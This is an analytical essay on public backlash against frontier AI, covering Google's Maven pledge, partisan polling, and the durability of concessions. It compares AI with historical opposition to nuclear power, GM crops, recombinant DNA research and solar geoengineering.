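In 2018, Google's employees won one of the clearest victories in any dispute about AI. Google was supplying technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When staff found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned.

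In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew its Maven contract when it ended the following year. Days later it published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and kept using AI to analyse drone footage.

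Google removed the list in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. They also wanted companies and governments to work together on AI that supports national security. That December, the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model.

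Employees remained organised after the concession ended. Some workers at Google's parent company formed a union in 2021, and others campaigned against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel. But they had lost much of their power to force a change. Pi and colleagues report that the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so executives could not let it lapse as they had with Maven. After sit-ins at its offices in April 2024, Google fired dozens of the protesters.

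Since 2018, other AI companies had begun seeking military work, technology firms had cut jobs, and national security had become a respectable reason for an AI company to expand. The original promise depended on conditions that made it easy for Google to keep, and no law or contract held the company to it once those conditions changed.

### Which concessions are hard to take back

Voluntary concessions are quick to win and easy to lose because an executive can grant or revoke them alone. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o a second time, and Google could drop its weapons pledge, without anyone's permission.

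Laws are harder to undo, but legislators can weaken them before they have much effect. Colorado replaced its law on automated decisions in 2026, two years after passing it, and New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect. Even people who win in court may have to keep up the pressure for years. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its Medicaid formula, about five years into the court case over it. It had not fully done so by 2026, according to Pi and colleagues.

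The most durable gains are often those that require the other side to act only once. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won compensation and the destruction of the pirated files, and a later chief executive can't easily reverse either. Blocking a data centre is nearly as durable, since a developer who has sold the land and moved elsewhere is unlikely to return. By contrast, a company that promises to test future models carefully has to keep that promise with every release.

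It is too early to rank the newest concessions by how long they last. Google's pledge lasted more than six years before it failed, while the local limits on data centres that voters approved in November 2026 were only weeks old at the end of the year. State legislatures could still override some of those limits. California's frontier law has applied since January 2026, but its hardest test will come when it first stops a large developer from doing something profitable.

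### Whether party loyalty will sustain opposition or split it

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. From 2021, Pew found them more likely to be more concerned than excited about it, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51% (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac University that they were very concerned. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

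Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* repeated the same question over time and found a clearer reversal. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall figure hardly moved from 46%. The respondents were online volunteers rather than a random sample, so the exact levels are doubtful, but a bias that stayed constant between surveys could not easily explain why the parties switched places.

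Views on data centres have also divided by party. In an October 2026 CNBC poll, reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 80% of Democrats opposed a data centre near their home and 4% supported one, while 24% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters supported one. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% favoured a pause. Yet even in this group, more people opposed a nearby data centre (40%) than supported one (29%). In The Conversation's August survey, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were opposed.

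The parties remain much closer on regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presents growing concern about AI's effect on the environment as common ground. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen most among Republicans, from 41% to 35% in a year, though they were still the most trusting group. So far, party loyalty has affected trust in AI more than support for regulation.

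Opposition could last longer if views split along party lines. A party has money, candidates and a reason to raise the issue at every election, and it can keep public attention on a grievance when news coverage fades. Democrats now have that reason on data centres, and they have the majorities in Congress to act on it.

But it would also make national concessions harder to win. Until January 2029, a federal law needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, and Democrats can't reach two-thirds without many Republicans. If Republican voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, their representatives will have less reason to support it. The 99–1 Senate vote that protected state AI laws in 2025 was possible because the issue wasn't identified with either party.

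Partisan shifts in worry about AI may also be temporary. Like trust in the government to regulate AI, worry seems to depend partly on who is in the White House, so the next Democratic president could reverse the pattern. Total concern would then stay high for years while opposition moved back and forth between the parties, and campaigners would have to rebuild much of their support after each change of government.

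## How AI compares with nuclear power, modified crops, recombinant DNA and solar geoengineering

Organised opposition to frontier AI is only a few years old, so nobody can tell how it will fare over several changes of government. Opposition to nuclear power, genetically modified crops, recombinant DNA and solar geoengineering has a longer history. In each case a small group of companies, scientists or officials made decisions that could affect many other people, and some of those people objected. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the conflict over recombinant DNA faded within about six years, while Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted since 1978.

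One possible reason for the difference is that opponents had more chances to block some technologies than others. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage at which someone can stop a project by refusing consent. A council's review of a building permit is a veto point if the council can deny the permit, but a hearing where residents can only comment is not.

### Nuclear power

Until the mid-1970s, the federal Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power in the United States and licensed reactors. Electricity companies decided what to build and where. Neighbours could see a plant being built but had to rely on experts to tell them how likely an accident was.

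American opinion began to turn against nuclear power before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which draws on more than 40 polls, reports that supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but only by two to one in October 1978. By then, 56% opposed a plant in their own community. After the accident, the lead of those who supported building more plants fell from 26 points to one, then recovered to 12 by January 1980. Opposition to a local plant hardly changed.

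Gallup asked about a local nuclear plant in 1976, 1979 and 1986, and Gallup (2026) lists the results since 2001. The question's wording changed between 1986 and 2001, so the long-term trend is approximate.

| Year | Opposed a nuclear plant in their area | In favour, or not opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 45% | 42% |
| 1979 | 60% | 33% |
| 1986 | 73% | 23% |
| 2001 | 63% | 34% |
| 2007 | 59% | 40% |
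| 2026 | 53% | 45% |

The October 1978 poll suggests that much of the rise between 1976 and 1979 came before Three Mile Island.

Researchers disagree about how the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, affected public support for nuclear power. The sociologist Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, wrote that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl turned a large majority against the technology. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports that his data showed opposition growing in the early 1980s, largely alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes only a slight, brief fall in support. Gallup's increase of 13 points doesn't show which account is right, because the two polls were seven years apart.

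The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 changed American opinion even less. Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy days before the accident and again a year later. The German government, by contrast, immediately shut eight reactors, and it closed the country's last three in 2023.

Answers to polls on nuclear power depended heavily on the wording, as with polls on pausing AI. Resources for the Future found that opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on what assurance of safety the question gave. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium until the safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Verasight found 67% support for an AI pause, which falls in the same range, and those supporters may include an equally small core of committed opponents of AI.

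#### Did opposition or cost stop construction?

American utilities were already pulling back from nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island. By September 1974 they had postponed 70 reactors they had ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, because demand for electricity had weakened and inflation made it hard to raise money. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites research showing that construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the accident. For a one-gigawatt reactor, that is an increase from about $1 billion to nearly $11 billion, before interest. By 1984 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that no electric utility would seriously consider ordering a reactor.

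But opponents may have caused some of the increase, since every lawsuit or hearing that delayed a half-built plant added to its cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with local opposition making nuclear power more expensive. France also had large protests, yet a state-owned utility built dozens of similar reactors with only modest cost increases within each series. Standard designs and fewer opportunities to object could both explain this.

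An accident can lead to rules that give local governments a way to block a project, as happened with the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. After the Three Mile Island accident, federal regulators required plants to have workable evacuation plans. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in planning. The utility agreed to close Shoreham in 1989, after spending about $6 billion on it and before it had operated commercially.

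Nuclear power's competitors also had a reason to encourage opposition to it. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that reactor construction slowed most in democracies, particularly those with large fossil fuel reserves. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study of the United States, found that fossil fuel donations to candidates for Congress increased after Chernobyl and became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Public fear may therefore have given the fossil fuel industry an opportunity to oppose nuclear power, rather than stopping the reactors on its own.

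#### Austria's referendum and the American recovery

Austria rejected nuclear power almost five months before Three Mile Island. In November 1978, its government held a referendum on whether to start a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Opponents won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some voters may have been trying to remove him. He stayed and won a larger majority the next year, but by then parliament had banned nuclear power. It added the ban to the constitution in 1999, and the restriction has now lasted 48 years.

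American support has recovered without any similar decision. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that it fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, when cheap oil and gas made nuclear power seem less necessary, and had returned to 61% by 2025. People are still more willing to accept nuclear power in general than a reactor near their homes. Opinion was favourable for most of 2004 to 2015, yet American utilities have completed only two of the reactors they ordered after 1978, both in Georgia and far over budget. By then, cost was probably a bigger obstacle than public hostility.

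Nuclear power is reviving partly because AI data centres need electricity. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island agreed to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have inserted or altered, often to help the plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Federal agencies regulated them under existing laws and required no special labels, so most shoppers could not tell which foods contained them.

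British shoppers accepted GM food at first. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. But that March, after years of saying beef was safe, the government admitted a probable link between a fatal human brain disease and beef from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). In the autumn, American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Nobody had shown that GM food was harmful, but people had a recent reason to distrust official assurances and no easy way to avoid GM soya.

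Supermarkets then became the most effective place to block GM food in Britain. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and larger chains such as Sainsbury's and Tesco followed in 1999. A few purchasing managers could decide for millions of shoppers, and each had to worry about losing customers to a GM-free rival. The tomato purée disappeared from the shelves, although the regulators who had approved it had not changed their minds.

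Opponents could also block GM crops through national governments, which voted on European approvals. From 1998 to 2004, enough governments refused new approvals to create an unofficial moratorium. The United States challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the ruling could not create demand for the crops among European farmers or shops. Since 2015, each EU country has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so in all or part of it.

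American opinion was not much friendlier than Europe's. In a 2014 Pew survey, only 37% of adults thought GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists. Yet more than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton is genetically modified. Vermont required labels, but Congress overrode its law in 2016 with a weaker national standard. The contrast with Europe suggests that hostile opinion had less effect where supermarkets and states gave people fewer ways to act on it. BSE, stronger Green parties and different farming systems must also explain some of the difference.

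#### GM Nation?

The British government sponsored a public debate, GM Nation?, in summer 2003, before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the debate's aim of informing ministers about public views, "particularly at the grass roots level". The government promised to consider those views alongside expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*), but did not promise to follow them.

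Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. The Independent reported that there were 675 meetings and 36,557 feedback forms, and that 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited small "narrow but deep" groups of people who had not volunteered for the debate, and tracked how their views changed over two weeks.

People who volunteer for a debate tend to care about the subject more than other people do. Suppose 36% of the public oppose a technology, and opponents are four times as likely as everyone else to return a form. Opponents will account for 69% of the forms, even if everybody answers honestly.

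An independent team checked for this bias by comparing the forms with a representative sample (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005, *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*). The pollster MORI had interviewed the sample of 1,363 people in their homes after the debate (Ipsos, *GM Food*). Of these, 36% opposed GM food and crops, 13% supported them and 39% were undecided (GMWatch, *Debates on GM criticised*). The researchers concluded that the debate had exaggerated outright opposition but had correctly identified widespread concern about risk and a desire for independent regulation.

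The small groups were also controversial. The organisers had presented them as a control that would show whether the volunteers' values differed from everyone else's. Two critics, Campbell and Townsend, disputed that the groups could show this. According to the Open University, the organisers then put more emphasis on how the groups' views had developed and less on the claim that the groups confirmed the volunteers were representative.

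The correction matters, but it does not vindicate the industry, because opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one even in the representative sample. The large undecided group could have moved either way, and supermarkets had little reason to take the risk.

In March 2004 British ministers rejected a general ban on GM crops and approved one variety of maize, with conditions. Its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore grew no GM crops commercially.

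European opposition to GM crops has lasted nearly three decades, but England and the EU are now loosening restrictions on plants made with newer methods such as gene editing. These methods can make small changes without adding a gene from another species. England passed a law easing its rules for such plants in 2023. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many of them from most GM requirements if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Older GM crops would stay under the strict rules.

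### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by combining genetic material from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy a gene or make a useful protein. In 1974 prominent molecular biologists feared that altered bacteria might spread disease and asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments.

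The scientists at Asilomar agreed to continue recombinant DNA research, with stricter containment for more dangerous work. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) records only four or five votes against the final statement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted it as interim rules the next day. The scientists had shown unusual restraint, but they had also decided among themselves what risks the public would face. Lawyers at the meeting had warned them that the public would insist on having a say. Botelho's *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (2019) notes that scholars of science have long criticised the meeting as insular.

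Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so the following year. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-highest of four levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university advertised a public meeting in a small newspaper notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a local newspaper reported the dispute, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. He asked why scientists wanted to do the work in such a crowded city and what would go into the sewers.

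In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended it by three months. The council also created a review board of seven residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury.

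The board recommended that research continue under stricter rules than the NIH required. The council accepted this in 1977, banned P4 work and set up a permanent biohazards committee. Residents with no stake in the research had helped write binding rules, which went further than consultation. Scientists still resented the rules. David Baltimore of MIT, an organiser of Asilomar, complained that the city forbade some work that the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere.

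#### Why the conflict faded

When the biotechnology company Biogen applied to open a laboratory in 1980, some neighbours were still frightened, and Vellucci asked what would happen if staff spilled something. When Biogen sought permission for a larger plant in 1982, no residents came to object. Vellucci had also changed his mind. Before another company's hearing that year, he privately told its chief executive that he would criticise the firm in public but wanted it in Cambridge.

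Jobs and taxes were a large part of the reason. Cambridge had lost factories, and a new state limit on property taxes made businesses more valuable to the city. The dangers had also not materialised. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of altered bacteria down a sink, which revived old fears, but no wider conflict followed.

The rules probably helped too. The Genetics Institute, another new company, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. About 200 residents attended a meeting in early 1981, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site. It then met organised resistance in Boston before settling in Cambridge. The technology was the same, but only Cambridge had already argued about it and agreed on rules. This comparison is only suggestive, because Cambridge also had MIT, Harvard and more experience of laboratories.

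Companies came to value the certainty. Banks and landlords asked the city to confirm that a firm had its approvals. By 2024, 90 communities in Greater Boston had passed rules of their own. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's strict ordinance helped keep the industry there. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) attributes residents' confidence to transparency and public participation, and reports that recent disputes were about nuisance and housing. The department oversees the system, so it has an interest in presenting it favorably. Opposition can also return, as when residents delayed a high-security laboratory in Boston for several years after 2003.

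### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere or brightening clouds with sea salt. Nobody does it on a scale that could affect the climate, but opponents have stopped small experiments, partly because they fear these would lead to larger ones.

A Harvard team planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of particles some 20 kilometres above the ground. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted it and that the technology carried unacceptable risks. Swedish environmental groups supported the council. The Swedish Space Corporation, which would have launched the balloon,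 withdrew, and the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the public had been heard. Harvard abandoned SCoPEx in March 2024.

The following month, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how the particles spread. They were not trying to change the weather. City officials said they had learned of the experiment from the *New York Times*. They halted it because it violated the ship's lease. Consultants for the city found no measurable health risk to residents, but the council voted unanimously in June not to let the work resume.

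Both experiments posed little physical danger, so their immediate risks can't explain the resistance. The Saami Council opposed the technology itself as well as the lack of consultation. In Alameda, secrecy about a minor test led to a dispute about trust. Residents also lost nothing they could notice when the work stopped, because they had received no product, income or tax revenue from it.

State legislators went much further. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft secretly spray the population with chemicals. The bans are not backlash, because no state had a geoengineering programme to reverse. They show that legislators can easily prohibit a technology that some people oppose and nobody uses.

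### What explains lasting opposition

The table sets AI beside the four older cases.

| Case | Who decided | What people could see | What triggered opposition | Who could block it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Utilities and regulators | Plants, bills and accidents | Local siting, safety fears and accidents | Courts, states and counties; voters in Austria | About 50 years, now weaker in the US |
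| GM crops in Europe | Companies and regulators | Labelled food, then mixed soya | Food scares and lost choice | Supermarkets and national governments | Nearly 30 years, now narrower |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Scientists and universities | Little before press coverage | A planned Harvard laboratory | City council | About six years |
| Solar geoengineering | University researchers | Little before press coverage | Tests without local consent | Host organisations, a city and states | Several years, still spreading |
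| Frontier AI | Company executives | Chatbots and data centres, but few internal tests | Data centres, a lost model and sexualised images | Local and state governments for data centres; almost nobody for US releases | Too early to tell |

Excluding the public helped start the disputes, but it doesn't explain why some lasted longer. Most Americans had no more say over GM food than Europeans did, yet they ate it. Including the public can also make a restriction permanent, as in Austria. Cambridge is the best evidence that giving people a real share in the decision can calm a conflict, but new jobs arrived at almost the same time and may also have helped.

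Accidents are even less necessary for backlash. Neither GM food nor solar geoengineering had an equivalent of Chernobyl, and Austrians voted against nuclear power before Three Mile Island. An accident may matter most when it changes the rules, as it did for Suffolk County, since public alarm often subsides within months.

Visible gains and losses better explain why opposition fades. Cambridge gained tax revenue, and Americans supported nuclear power more when they worried about energy. Europeans gained little from the first GM crops, which mainly helped farmers. But gains and losses alone can't explain why Europe and the United States differed, since American shoppers also saw few benefits.

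Veto points best explain why some technologies stayed blocked. Supermarkets and governments kept GM crops out of Europe, and a law preserved the result of Austria's very close vote against nuclear power. But a veto point produces a lasting restriction only if the people who hold it have a continuing reason to use it. Cambridge's council could have banned recombinant DNA research but chose to regulate it. Veto points also explain what happened to a technology better than they explain what people thought of it.

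Four cases can't prove any of this. If each of the four explanations is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Like the 43 AI disputes, these cases are well known because people fought over them, so they can't show how often exclusion leads to opposition. The cases also aren't independent. ETC Group, for example, brought experience from campaigning against GM seeds to its later campaign against geoengineering. The contrast between GM crops in America and Europe deserves the most weight because the technology and the period were the same, but many other things differed.

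### Where AI fits

Data centres are AI's closest parallel to nuclear plants. Both need land, permits and a grid connection, and both put local burdens on people who may gain little. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) put opposition to a nuclear plant at 53%. Opposition to data centres is close to the level nuclear plants faced just after Chernobyl. If veto points matter as much as they seem to have in the older cases, restrictions on data centres could last even if opposition weakens.

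American model releases are more like American GM food, since critics of either have few ways to stop a product before it reaches the public. Unlike GM ingredients, AI is something people know they are using. Many rely on it every week, so a general ban would take away a tool they value and be much harder to sustain than Tennessee's ban on geoengineering. But regular use also gives people more chances to find faults.

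Insiders in both recombinant DNA research and AI raised the alarm and asked for restraint, but the comparison with Asilomar is less flattering to AI companies than this suggests. The NIH could withhold grants from university scientists who ignored the rules, whereas frontier companies raise their own money. Biotechnology firms accepted Cambridge's rules when these let them build there without fear of a sudden ban. AI companies that face a different fight in every town may come to want similar certainty about data centres, but they need it less for model releases.

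AI also changes faster. Cambridge's board spent four months considering one kind of laboratory, while OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical. To avoid always judging the previous model, a citizen board for AI would need a permanent role and access to tests before release.

Fear of falling behind China also gives American politicians a reason to override local vetoes on AI, which they did not have with Alameda's salt-spray experiment. But international competition did not force Europe to plant GM crops, partly because Europe could import GM soya for animal feed. A country or town that refuses data centres can likewise keep using models that run elsewhere. Developers can also move their work. During the recombinant DNA dispute, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some of his gene experiments to a British military laboratory to avoid delays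 in Cambridge, and AI developers may similarly build outside towns that cap data centres.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare opinion on AI with opinion on nuclear energy, which has responded strongly to perceived risks and dramatic events. So far, the public response in the summer of 2026 looks more like the mild one after Three Mile Island than Germany's after Fukushima. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did not change most people's lives. An AI accident that cut off a city's water or emptied people's bank accounts could have a much larger effect, especially if legislators then gave an authority the power to refuse a release.

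Private companies could also create a veto point without new laws, as British supermarkets did with GM food. Cloud providers, app stores, insurers and large employers could refuse to carry, cover or buy a model until outsiders had tested it. Cloud providers are the least likely to do so, since several of the largest also build or invest in frontier models.
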